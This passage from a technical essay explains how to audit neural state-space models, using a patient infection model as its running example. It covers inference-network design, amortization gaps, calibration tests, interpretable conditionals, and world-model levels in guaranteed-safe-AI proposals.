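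$$p(z_{1:N}\mid x_{1:N})=p(z_1\mid x_{1:N})\prod_{t=2}^{N}p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},x_t,\dots,x_N).$$

If the model includes treatments, each factor must also condition on the previous dose and all later ones. A low temperature tomorrow is weaker evidence of a mild infection today if the patient receives a large dose in between.

Future measurements can noticeably improve the estimate of today's infection. Suppose today's infection has variance 1, tomorrow's is 0.8 times today's plus noise of variance 0.36, and each thermometer reading adds noise of variance 1. Today's reading reduces the variance of today's infection to 0.50, and tomorrow's reading reduces it further, to 0.40.

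Krishnan and colleagues trained the same deep Markov model on piano music with four different inference networks. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of held-out pieces, so lower is better.

| Inputs to the inference network | Bach chorales | Nottingham | Piano | MuseData |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous state, present and future | 6.61 | 3.14 | 8.47 | 7.28 |
| Previous state, past and present | 7.02 | 3.45 | 9.38 | 8.30 |
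| Previous state and all measurements | 6.63 | 3.25 | 8.41 | 7.13 |
| All measurements, no previous state | 6.70 | 3.27 | 9.19 | 8.76 |

The first network has the inputs that d-separation requires, and it did about as well as the third while using half as many parameters. Leaving out the future made the results worse on all four collections. Leaving out the previous state did little harm on two collections but made the results much worse on the other two.

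Many well-known models nevertheless leave out the future, including the variational recurrent network and PlaNet. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, show why this does more damage than a mere loss of precision. Let $c$ be the inputs the network receives and $\bar c$ the ones it lacks. All patients with the same $c$ have to share one estimate, and the estimate with the best average ELBO is

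$$q(z\mid c)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\mathbb E_{\bar c\mid c}[\log p(z\mid c,\bar c)]\big).$$

The correct posterior given $c$ is the plain average, $\mathbb E_{\bar c\mid c}[p(z\mid c,\bar c)]$. Suppose tomorrow's measurements will show that today's infection is near −2 or near 2, with equal probability and variance 0.25 in each case. The correct posterior today has two peaks. Maximising the ELBO instead gives a single Gaussian centred at 0 with variance 0.25, so both likely values are four standard deviations from its mean. A larger or more flexible network gives the same answer, because the missing input $\bar c$ causes the error.

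The error disappears if the previous state fully determines the next one, or if the current measurements fully reveal the state. Neither condition holds for the patient model. Bayer and colleagues suspect that one or the other often holds in standard benchmarks, including simulated control tasks, which would explain why some earlier studies found little benefit from using future measurements.

A doctor on day five has no measurements from later days, so the inference network should approximate the posterior given a five-day chart. The developers should therefore train it on charts of different lengths.

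### What message passing solves

The structured variational autoencoder avoids part of this problem because its message passing combines the encoder's conjugate potentials with the model's own transition. Its estimates therefore keep all the dependencies in the prior, including those between days. Lin and colleagues point out that an ordinary encoder that handles each day separately cannot carry information from the first three days to the tenth, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

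Message passing also handles the competition between $I_1$ and $K_1$ in the patient model, because the collider $K_2$ is part of the prior. It fails when a single measurement depends on several latent variables. Suppose kidney trouble raised the temperature as much as infection does. If both variables have variance 1 and the thermometer adds noise of variance 1, their correlation after a reading is −0.5, because for a given temperature, more of one means less of the other. Separate potentials for infection and kidney trouble cannot create this correlation. The best independent estimate has the right means but gives each variable a variance of 0.50 instead of the true 0.67, so it is overconfident.

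In *Structured Recognition for Generative Models with Explaining Away*, Yu, Soulat and colleagues (2022) solve this by letting the encoder output potentials that each cover several latent variables. They prove that the best ELBO with such potentials is at least as high as with separate ones. In a model of scalp recordings, the standardised prediction error was 0.27, compared with 0.35 for a similar method that treats the latent processes as independent. For recordings from individual rat neurons, the errors were 0.47 and 0.55, but the standard deviations over five runs were almost 0.2, so that difference could be chance.

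Message passing is slow in large models, so researchers have more recently tried to get the same benefit from the inference network's design. Fan, Padilla and colleagues (*Amortized Structural Variational Inference*, 2026) build dependences between neighbouring latent variables into the network. They report more accurate posteriors and predictions than with independent latent variables, and results equal to those of a slower structured method. *Amortized Structured Stochastic Variational Inference for Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models* (2026) restores the missing dependence between the latent variables and the uncertain function that maps them to the data. The same dependence arises in the patient model if the developers make its networks' weights random.

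### Errors that remain with the right arrows

An inference network can have all the arrows it needs and still be inaccurate. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) splits the remaining error into two parts. The approximation gap is the divergence between the true posterior and the best distribution of the kind the network can output, such as a Gaussian with independent components. The amortization gap is the extra error from using one network for all cases instead of finding the best distribution for each case separately.

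They measured both gaps, in nats per image, for networks that output independent Gaussians.

| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Photographs with reduced colours | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap was the larger one on the two harder collections. Larger encoders reduced it on the digits and the clothing. A developer can also start from the network's output and improve it for each case, an approach that *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) reviews. However, Margossian and Blei (2024) show in *Amortized Variational Inference* that in some models, including hidden Markov models, no inference network of the kind they study can close the gap completely.

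These figures come from the training images, and new data can be harder. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) found that when a variational autoencoder overfitted handwritten digits, most of the overfitting was in the inference network. An auditor should therefore measure the inference network's accuracy on data from patients the developers did not use for training.

### How a poor inference network distorts the model

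The ELBO is the log-probability of the data minus the inference network's error, so training can raise the ELBO by making the model's posterior easier to approximate, even if the model then fits the data less well.

This can leave an arrow in the graph with no effect, as in the example of the two infections. Suppose 19% of patients have a fever, as the true model predicts, and the inference network treats $A$ and $B$ as independent. We can compare the true model with one in which only $A$ causes fever, keeping the probability of each infection at 0.1.

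| Model | Average log-probability | Best average ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| Either infection causes a fever | −0.486 | −0.608 |
| Only $A$ causes a fever | −0.523 | −0.523 |

The true model fits better, but the wrong one has the higher ELBO because it involves no explaining away. Training would therefore produce the wrong model. The diagram would still show an arrow from $B$ to fever, but the fever network's output would not depend on $B$.

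Cremer and colleagues found the same kind of adaptation in real training runs. When they trained a model of handwritten digits with an inference network that output independent Gaussians, the best independent Gaussian was 1.43 nats from the true posterior. When they trained the same design with a more flexible inference network, that distance was 24.6 nats. So if the latent variables in a trained model look almost independent given the data, the inference network used in training may be the reason.

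Missing inputs can even cause posterior collapse. Bayer and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the data have variance 1, the model is $x=az$ plus noise of variance 0.1, and the inference network receives no data. The true model has $a=0.95$ and an average log-probability of −1.42. For a given $a$, the best ELBO is $-4.77-\tfrac12\ln(1+10a^2)$, which is highest at $a=0$. Training would therefore set $a$ to 0, so the model would ignore $z$ and its average log-probability would fall to −4.77.

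They also trained models on real data, with and without giving the inference network future measurements. For handwritten digits generated row by row, the ELBO was −88.5 when the inference network could use all rows and −99.0 when it could use only the rows so far. The model trained with all rows generated most digits about equally often, as in the data, while the other got the right frequency only for 1 and 3. For drone flights, they replaced both inference networks with the same slow filtering method before comparing forecasts, so any difference had to come from the models. The model trained with future measurements still predicted the drone's final position better in almost all cases.

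*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that limiting the inference network's capacity can keep both the network and the model from overfitting. This is a reasonable way to improve predictions, but an auditor who wants to interpret the latent variables needs to know whether the restriction affected them.

If the developers find a missing arrow, they should retrain the model and the inference network together. Retraining only the inference network improves the estimates doctors see but leaves any distortion in the model uncorrected.

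### Testing on simulated patients

For patients simulated from the trained model, an auditor knows the true infection and kidney function, and can use them to test the inference network:

1. Draw 1,000 patients from the model, and keep both their latent states and their charts.
2. Run the inference network on each chart and draw 99 values of the variable of interest, such as infection on day two.
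3. Count how many of the 99 values are below the true one. If the network is exact, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely.
4. Plot the counts. Too many near 0 and 99 mean that the network is overconfident, and too many in the middle mean that it is too cautious.

Habermann and colleagues use this method, called simulation-based calibration, to check whether their networks have trained properly. In the example where one thermometer reading depends on two latent variables, 90% intervals from the independent estimate contain the true value only 85% of the time. With 1,000 simulated patients, chance variation is about one percentage point, so the test would easily detect this five-point shortfall.

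Two kinds of bad network pass the calibration check. The first outputs the prior for every patient, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. To catch it, the auditor should also measure the size of the errors. In the earlier fever example, the typical error is 1 for the prior and 0.71 for the exact posterior. The second gets each latent variable's distribution right but misses the dependence between them, like the network that gives each infection a probability of 0.526. To catch it, the auditor also has to test combinations, such as whether the patient has at least one infection.

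Krishnan and colleagues made a similar comparison on simulated linear sequences, for which a Kalman smoother gives the exact answer. The networks that combined the previous state with future measurements became as accurate as the smoother. A network that used only past and present measurements, without the previous state, did worse.

### Comparing with slow inference

Real patients may not resemble those simulated from the model. For a few dozen real charts, the auditor has time to compute the posterior with a slow sampling program such as Stan and compare it with the network's output. These charts should include ordinary patients, patients with missing measurements, and cases with competing explanations, such as high creatinine after a severe infection.

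Habermann and colleagues used Stan to check an inference network for a model of UK robin counts, which has more than 6,500 parameters. Stan took about 35 minutes and the network about 4 seconds, after 12 hours of training. Most estimates agreed closely, but the network's were slightly too low for the two parameters that describe how much robin numbers vary between regions and between survey squares. Someone studying that variation would need Stan's estimates.

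An auditor can use less computation by optimising the ELBO separately for each selected patient, as Cremer and colleagues did for their images. Comparing the result with the network's output measures the amortization gap, but it cannot detect errors caused by the network's output family. For the patient with a fever, optimising over independent distributions would again make one infection certain and give the other a probability of 0.1. An auditor who made only this comparison would find perfect agreement, so at least some of the selected cases need a sampler or an exact calculation.

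## Examining or restricting the neural conditionals

The auditor still has to check the developers' claim that a higher dose reduces the infection. The graph shows that the dose can affect the infection but not in which direction, so the auditor has to examine the function that the infection network computes. This is much easier because the graph limits the network to two inputs, yesterday's infection and yesterday's dose.

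An auditor can study the finished network, or ask the developers to replace it with something simpler.

| Option | What it reveals | Cost in fit |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the output over a grid | The shape of every effect, at the grid points | None |
| Prove bounds on the output | Limits that hold for every input in a range | None |
| Use a linear or monotone form | The direction of each effect, and its size if linear | Large if the real effect has another form |
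| Use a formula or a set of rules | The whole conditional, if it is short | Whatever the formula or rules leave out |
| Reverse engineer the network | How the weights produce the behaviour | None, but it takes a lot of work |

### Sweeping a network over a grid

For the infection network, the auditor picks 50 infection levels and 50 doses, runs the network on all 2,500 pairs, and plots the mean and standard deviation it returns. On this grid, the claim holds if the mean falls as the dose rises at every infection level. Because infection is a latent variable, higher values can mean less infection, so the auditor should first check that the temperature network's output rises with the infection level. The kidney network also needs 2,500 runs, and the temperature and creatinine networks need 50 each, for a total of 5,100 runs for the whole model.

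Checking only the mean of a conditional distribution can mislead an auditor. Suppose a higher dose lowers the mean of tomorrow's infection level from 1.0 to 0.8 but raises the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.6. The chance of an infection level above 1.8 then rises from 0.4% to 4.8%.

The graph saves more work in larger models. If a model has twenty scalar variables with two parents each, its conditionals need $20\times50^2=50{,}000$ runs. A single function of all twenty variables would need $50^{20}$, or about $10^{34}$, which would take about $3\times10^{17}$ years at a billion runs per second.

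A grid can miss changes between its points. In the earlier example of a hidden dose, the kidney network recovered the dose from the third decimal place of the infection variable. Fifty points between −3 and 3 are 0.12 apart, so at most one falls between 1.30 and 1.31, where the hidden dose is. A second sweep of that interval in steps of 0.0002 would show the predicted kidney function falling as the hidden dose rises.

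Formal bounds cover the gaps. The simplest method passes a range through the network instead of a number. Take a small network with infection $i$ between 1 and 2, dose $d$ between 0 and 1, and output

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(i-d)-\mathrm{ReLU}(i-2d).$$

Each ReLU unit lies between 0 and 2, so the output must lie between −2 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1. The bound is loose because the method does not account for both units receiving the same $i$ and $d$. If we cut each input range into ten parts, calculate bounds for each of the 100 boxes, and take the lowest and highest values, we get −0.2 to 1.1. An auditor can use such bounds to prove, for example, that the infection network's noise never falls below a stated level. As with a grid, the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs.

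### Parents with many dimensions

The number of arrows in a graph is a poor guide to how much work it takes to examine the conditionals. Covering a single 32-dimensional parent at 50 values per dimension would take $50^{32}$ runs, about $2\times10^{54}$, and even two values per dimension would take 4.3 billion. The deep Markov model that Krishnan and colleagues trained on music has a 100-dimensional state, so covering it this way is even less feasible.

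The auditor might instead look for a few important directions in the state. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tried this on a recurrent model of two colliding objects. The model's hidden state had 192 numbers, although eight are enough to describe the objects' positions and velocities. They trained the model on pairs of simulations that differed in one velocity, and used the differences between its hidden states to find the important directions.

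A single edit along four directions put the model on the changed course for 12 steps without further correction. Four was the smallest number of directions tried that passed the tests. However, edits to an object's position failed the tests, and the effect of a velocity edit spread to the rest of the hidden state within one step. Sweeping these four directions would therefore show how the model responds to a changed velocity but not describe the whole transition.

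### How small errors add up

A network that looks accurate for one day can give poor forecasts over many days. We can measure its error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the model's distribution for the next day is within 0.01 of the real one from every state, the errors over 50 days can add up to at most $50\times0.01=0.5$.

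A slightly more careful calculation gives $1-0.99^{50}=0.395$. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reasoning for safety proofs. If a world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a plan provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$.

The kind of error matters as much as its size. Suppose real patients have a 1% chance of sudden kidney failure each day, and the kidney network assigns it zero probability. The network's daily error is only 0.01, but within 50 days 39.5% of patients have a kidney failure that is impossible under the model.

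Suppose the infection network's mean is 0.015 too high, with noise of standard deviation 0.6, which is also a daily error of 0.01. If 80% of an infection carries over to the next day, so does 80% of the accumulated error, and the mean is never more than 0.075 too high. Even for events that involve all 50 days, the error in probability is only about 0.07. An auditor with limited time should therefore look first for rare but serious outcomes that the network rules out.

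### Linear, monotone and additive forms

The developers can make a conditional easier to read by limiting what it can represent. A linear formula is the easiest to check, but, as with the structured variational autoencoder, it can misdescribe an infection that levels off.

A monotone network is less restrictive. The developers feed it the negative of the dose and allow only non-negative weights on every path from that input to the mean. If the activation functions never decrease, as with ReLU, the predicted infection can't rise with the dose. The relationship can still be nonlinear, and the dose can still matter more for some infections than for others.

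With this restriction, the claim that a higher dose never increases the mean infection holds for any weights. But the claim is now an assumption, so the trained model is no longer evidence for it. If some patients got worse on high doses, the model could not show it. The developers should also train an unrestricted version and compare the two on held-out patients.

Sick and Dürr (2025), in *Interpretable Neural Causal Models with TRAM-DAGs*, let the modeller choose a form for each arrow. For a variable $X$ with parents $a$ and $b$, one version is

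$$P(X\le x\mid a,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h(x)}},\qquad h(x)=h_0(x)+\beta a+\gamma(b).$$

The increasing function $h_0$ sets the shape of the distribution, which can have several peaks. The parent $a$ has a linear effect with coefficient $\beta$. A neural network computes $\gamma$, the effect of the parent $b$, and an auditor can plot it as a single curve.

The coefficient is easy to interpret because raising $a$ by one unit multiplies the odds that $X$ is at most $x$ by $e^\beta$, whatever $x$ is. If $\beta=0.7$ for the dose, one more unit roughly doubles the odds that tomorrow's infection is at or below any given level. A 50% chance becomes 67%, and a 10% chance becomes 18%.

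This version assumes that the dose changes the odds by the same factor at every infection level, so it doesn't fit a drug that works on mild infections but not on severe ones. Sick and Dürr also offer a fully flexible version, in which $h_0$ depends on the parents, but then no single number or curve describes an arrow. They recommend choosing the most readable version that does not lose too much likelihood on test data.

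In a simulation with true coefficients of 2, −0.2 and 0.3, their method estimated 1.98, −0.21 and 0.26. When they used a neural curve for a linear effect, the curve came out approximately straight. But they used the fully flexible version for their comparisons with other neural causal models, and tested the readable versions on data simulated from models of the same kind. The results therefore don't show how much fit the readable versions would lose on hospital records. The method also assumes that every variable is observed, but infection is not observed.

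Kolmogorov–Arnold networks use plottable curves throughout. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, every connection in such a network has its own learned curve, and each node adds up the curves that reach it. With a single layer, the effects of infection and dose can only add. A second layer allows them to interact. For example, the network can compute the product of infection and dose as

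$$I\cdot D=\tfrac14\big[(I+D)^2-(I-D)^2\big].$$

The curves in the second layer are then plotted against $I+D$ and $I-D$, which have no clinical meaning. The review similarly describes features in general as units of analysis, not complete explanations of how a network works.

### Formulas in place of networks

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that reproduces a network's output or the original data. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) describes how the method builds candidate expressions from basic operators and scores them on accuracy and simplicity. If the search finds a short formula for the infection network, a clinician can read the entire conditional.

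The formulas aren't always readable, though. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists the results of several methods on the same test problems. On one, the popular program PySR returned an exponential plus a sine. On another, it returned a dozen nested hyperbolic functions, which a clinician would find no easier to check than a neural network.

The loss in accuracy depends on which model we use for comparison. *T-SHRED* (2025) predicts the state of a physical system from a few sensors, using a transformer that learns differential equations for its latent state. According to the paper, adding the equations did not reduce the transformer's capacity to fit the data, but older recurrent networks predicted the next state more accurately than the transformers.

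An auditor who works from a formula also has to measure how much the formula differs from the network it describes. By the earlier calculation, a formula whose mean is off by only 0.015 may be good enough, but one that leaves out a rare failure is not.

### Reverse engineering a network

When the developers need the full network, an auditor can try to work out how it computes its output. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* for recurrent networks trained to imitate hidden Markov models, which are state-space models with a few discrete states. Their simplest hidden Markov model has two states and a 5% chance of switching between them at each step. One state almost always outputs 1, and the other almost always outputs 3. The network that imitated it took random noise as input and had 150 units and, according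 to its published equations, 37,950 weights.

Without noise, the network's activity settled at a single point. With noise, it moved around a loop with two slow regions, one for each common output. While the activity was in a slow region, about 70 neurons accumulated the noise until they activated one of two groups of three "kick neurons", which quickly pushed the activity to the other region.

Torre and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the neurons directly. When they silenced the kick neurons, or cut off the noise that reached them through the accumulating neurons, the network stopped switching. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the network overshoot. Similar changes to other neurons left the switching intact. These results are much stronger evidence than a plot of the activity because they show that the kick neurons cause the switches.

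The networks trained on chains of three, four or five states represented the intermediate states by changing how the output depended on the position along the loop. They formed no additional slow regions, so their structure differed from that of the models they imitated. An auditor who expected one region for each state in the diagram would have misunderstood these networks.

These networks were small, with at most 200 units and three possible outputs. The explanation shows why they switch, but it doesn't bound how wrong their probabilities could be in an unusual state. In the patient model, the graph would at least divide the task, because each transition network computes only one conditional. An auditor could therefore check any proposed mechanism against a complete sweep of that network's two inputs.

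### Replacing the transition network with rules

If people already know how a system changes, its transition doesn't have to be a neural network. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) introduced concept-grounded world models in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*. In these models, written rules predict the next state and only the encoder is neural. They tested the models on two grid games. In Two Rooms, an agent has to press a button that opens a door and then reach a goal without stepping on lava. In Ice Slider, the agent slides until it hits a rock or the edge.

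The encoder converts an image into a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as "there is a wall here", in each cell. The rules then compute the next state. For example, if the agent moves right and the cell to its right has no wall, the agent will be in that cell in the next state.

For each recorded game, the encoder receives only labels such as whether the agent eventually reached the goal or stepped on lava, never the correct concepts. Further rules provide the rest of the training signal. For instance, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, the cell to its right must contain a wall or the closed door.

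Andreoni and colleagues compared their rule-based model with LeWorldModel, which uses neural networks for both the encoder and the transition. They read concepts from LeWorldModel's latent state with a probe trained on the correct answers. In the hardest version of Two Rooms, with 3,200 training games, both models located the agent and the door perfectly in the current image. After 40 predicted steps, the rule-based model still had an F1 score of 1.00, while LeWorldModel scored 0.86. With only 50 training games, the rule-based model scored 0.98 after 40 steps and LeWorldModel scored 0.57. Exact rules add no error, so the rule-based model's only mistakes come from its encoder.

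The difference in planning was larger. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | Rules | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with a button and a door | 100.0% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100.0% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, in the fewest possible moves | 100.0% | 3.6% |

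LeWorldModel had the advantage of receiving a reward signal for every frame and a new image after every five moves, while the rule-based model planned from the first image alone. But the rule-based model started with a complete and correct description of each game. The researchers also gave it the new rules for the moving door, whereas LeWorldModel had never seen such a door. The results show how valuable correct rules are when they are available, but they are weak evidence about problems where nobody knows the rules.

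Readable rules also don't guarantee that the encoder applies the concepts correctly. It can satisfy the rule about walls by predicting that there is no agent anywhere, because the rule then never applies. Andreoni and colleagues prevented this by blocking the part of the gradient that would change the evidence in a rule. Without this step, the average F1 score in the hardest version of Two Rooms fell from 1.00 to 0.25.

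The method assumes complete rules, no randomness, and concepts that are fully visible in a single image. The patient model meets none of these conditions. Andreoni and colleagues suggest combining rules with learned components, and a hospital could use rules for the parts it knows exactly, such as the dosing protocol.

### The standard in safety proposals

Dalrymple and colleagues set a much higher standard for AI systems that could cause serious harm. They propose that a verifier check an AI system against a written safety specification, such as a limit on the probability of injury, by proof or by calculating a reliable bound. The verifier relies on a world model to predict the effects of the system's actions, so the guarantee depends on that model. They rank the options for the world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

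| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI system |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to specific models that people have made |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly learned, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
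| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A readable graph with unexamined networks doesn't fit neatly on this scale. It resembles Level 3, except that the experts have audited only the arrows, and a probabilistic causal model also includes its conditionals. Level 2 doesn't fit either, because it involves a distribution over many causal models and this is a single model.

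For most specifications, such a model belongs at Level 1. For example, to show that the chance of dangerous creatinine stays below 1%, the verifier needs the numbers that the networks produce, which nobody has checked. But if a specification requires only that today's dose has no effect on tomorrow's creatinine, the verifier can show this from the graph's missing arrows alone. Once experts accept that the effects those arrows would represent are also absent in real patients, the model provides Level 3 evidence for that specification.

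Dalrymple and colleagues allow different levels within one system, so an auditor could rate each network separately. The patient model's four networks are small enough for clinicians to review all their plots. The latent variables are the greater obstacle, because a clinician can't judge a plot of infection against dose without evidence that the variable measures infection. A deep Markov model with a 100-dimensional state would stay at Level 1 for almost everything, even if its diagram is simple.

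Efficiency can also conflict with readability. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies world models as test environments for AI agents. Many models can give an agent exactly the same experiences, and the paper shows that none of them is best in every respect. Allowing quasi-probabilities, which can be negative, can compress a model further but makes its states harder to interpret. An auditor would therefore prefer the larger model, though a developer who needs millions of test runs may prefer the compressed one.

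### Foundation models as conditionals

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a probabilistic programming language in which a conditional distribution can be a foundation model, a much larger, pretrained network such as a language model. In the patient model, a language model could generate the nurse's daily note, given the patient's infection and kidney function.

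The graph's guarantees would still hold. As long as the prompt contains only those two numbers and the language model keeps no memory between calls, the note is independent of earlier doses given the day's state. An auditor could run the language model on all 2,500 pairs of inputs, but each output would be a distribution over texts, which is much harder to check than a mean and a variance.

Mineault and colleagues argue that separate modules with clear interfaces let engineers verify each one independently. This is an advantage over a single large network, but it doesn't make a language model easy to verify. Verification is easier if the language model writes a short probabilistic program that serves as the conditional, because experts can read the program and ignore the network that wrote it. Mineault and colleagues regard distributions over such programs as a key case. Dalrymple and colleagues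 think that world models written this way could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

Dalrymple and colleagues also raise an objection to their own standard. Many world models have to include people, who may be too complex for any model of them to be both accurate and interpretable. They concede that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may be fundamental in some cases. They propose that the world model list a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting exactly what people will do. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

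Suppose patients take the antibiotic at home, and the specification limits the risk of kidney failure to 1%. The risk is 0.2% for patients who take every dose and 3% for those who take none. If a model predicts that 95% of patients take every dose and the rest take none, the average risk is 0.34% and the treatment passes. Under the stricter rule, the treatment fails because the verifier has to consider a patient who takes none.

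The stricter model is easy to audit because it contains no theory of why patients skip doses, but someone still has to choose the set of behaviours. The guarantee does not cover anything patients really do that the set leaves out, such as taking two days' doses at once. But if the set includes everything they could possibly do, hardly any treatment will pass.
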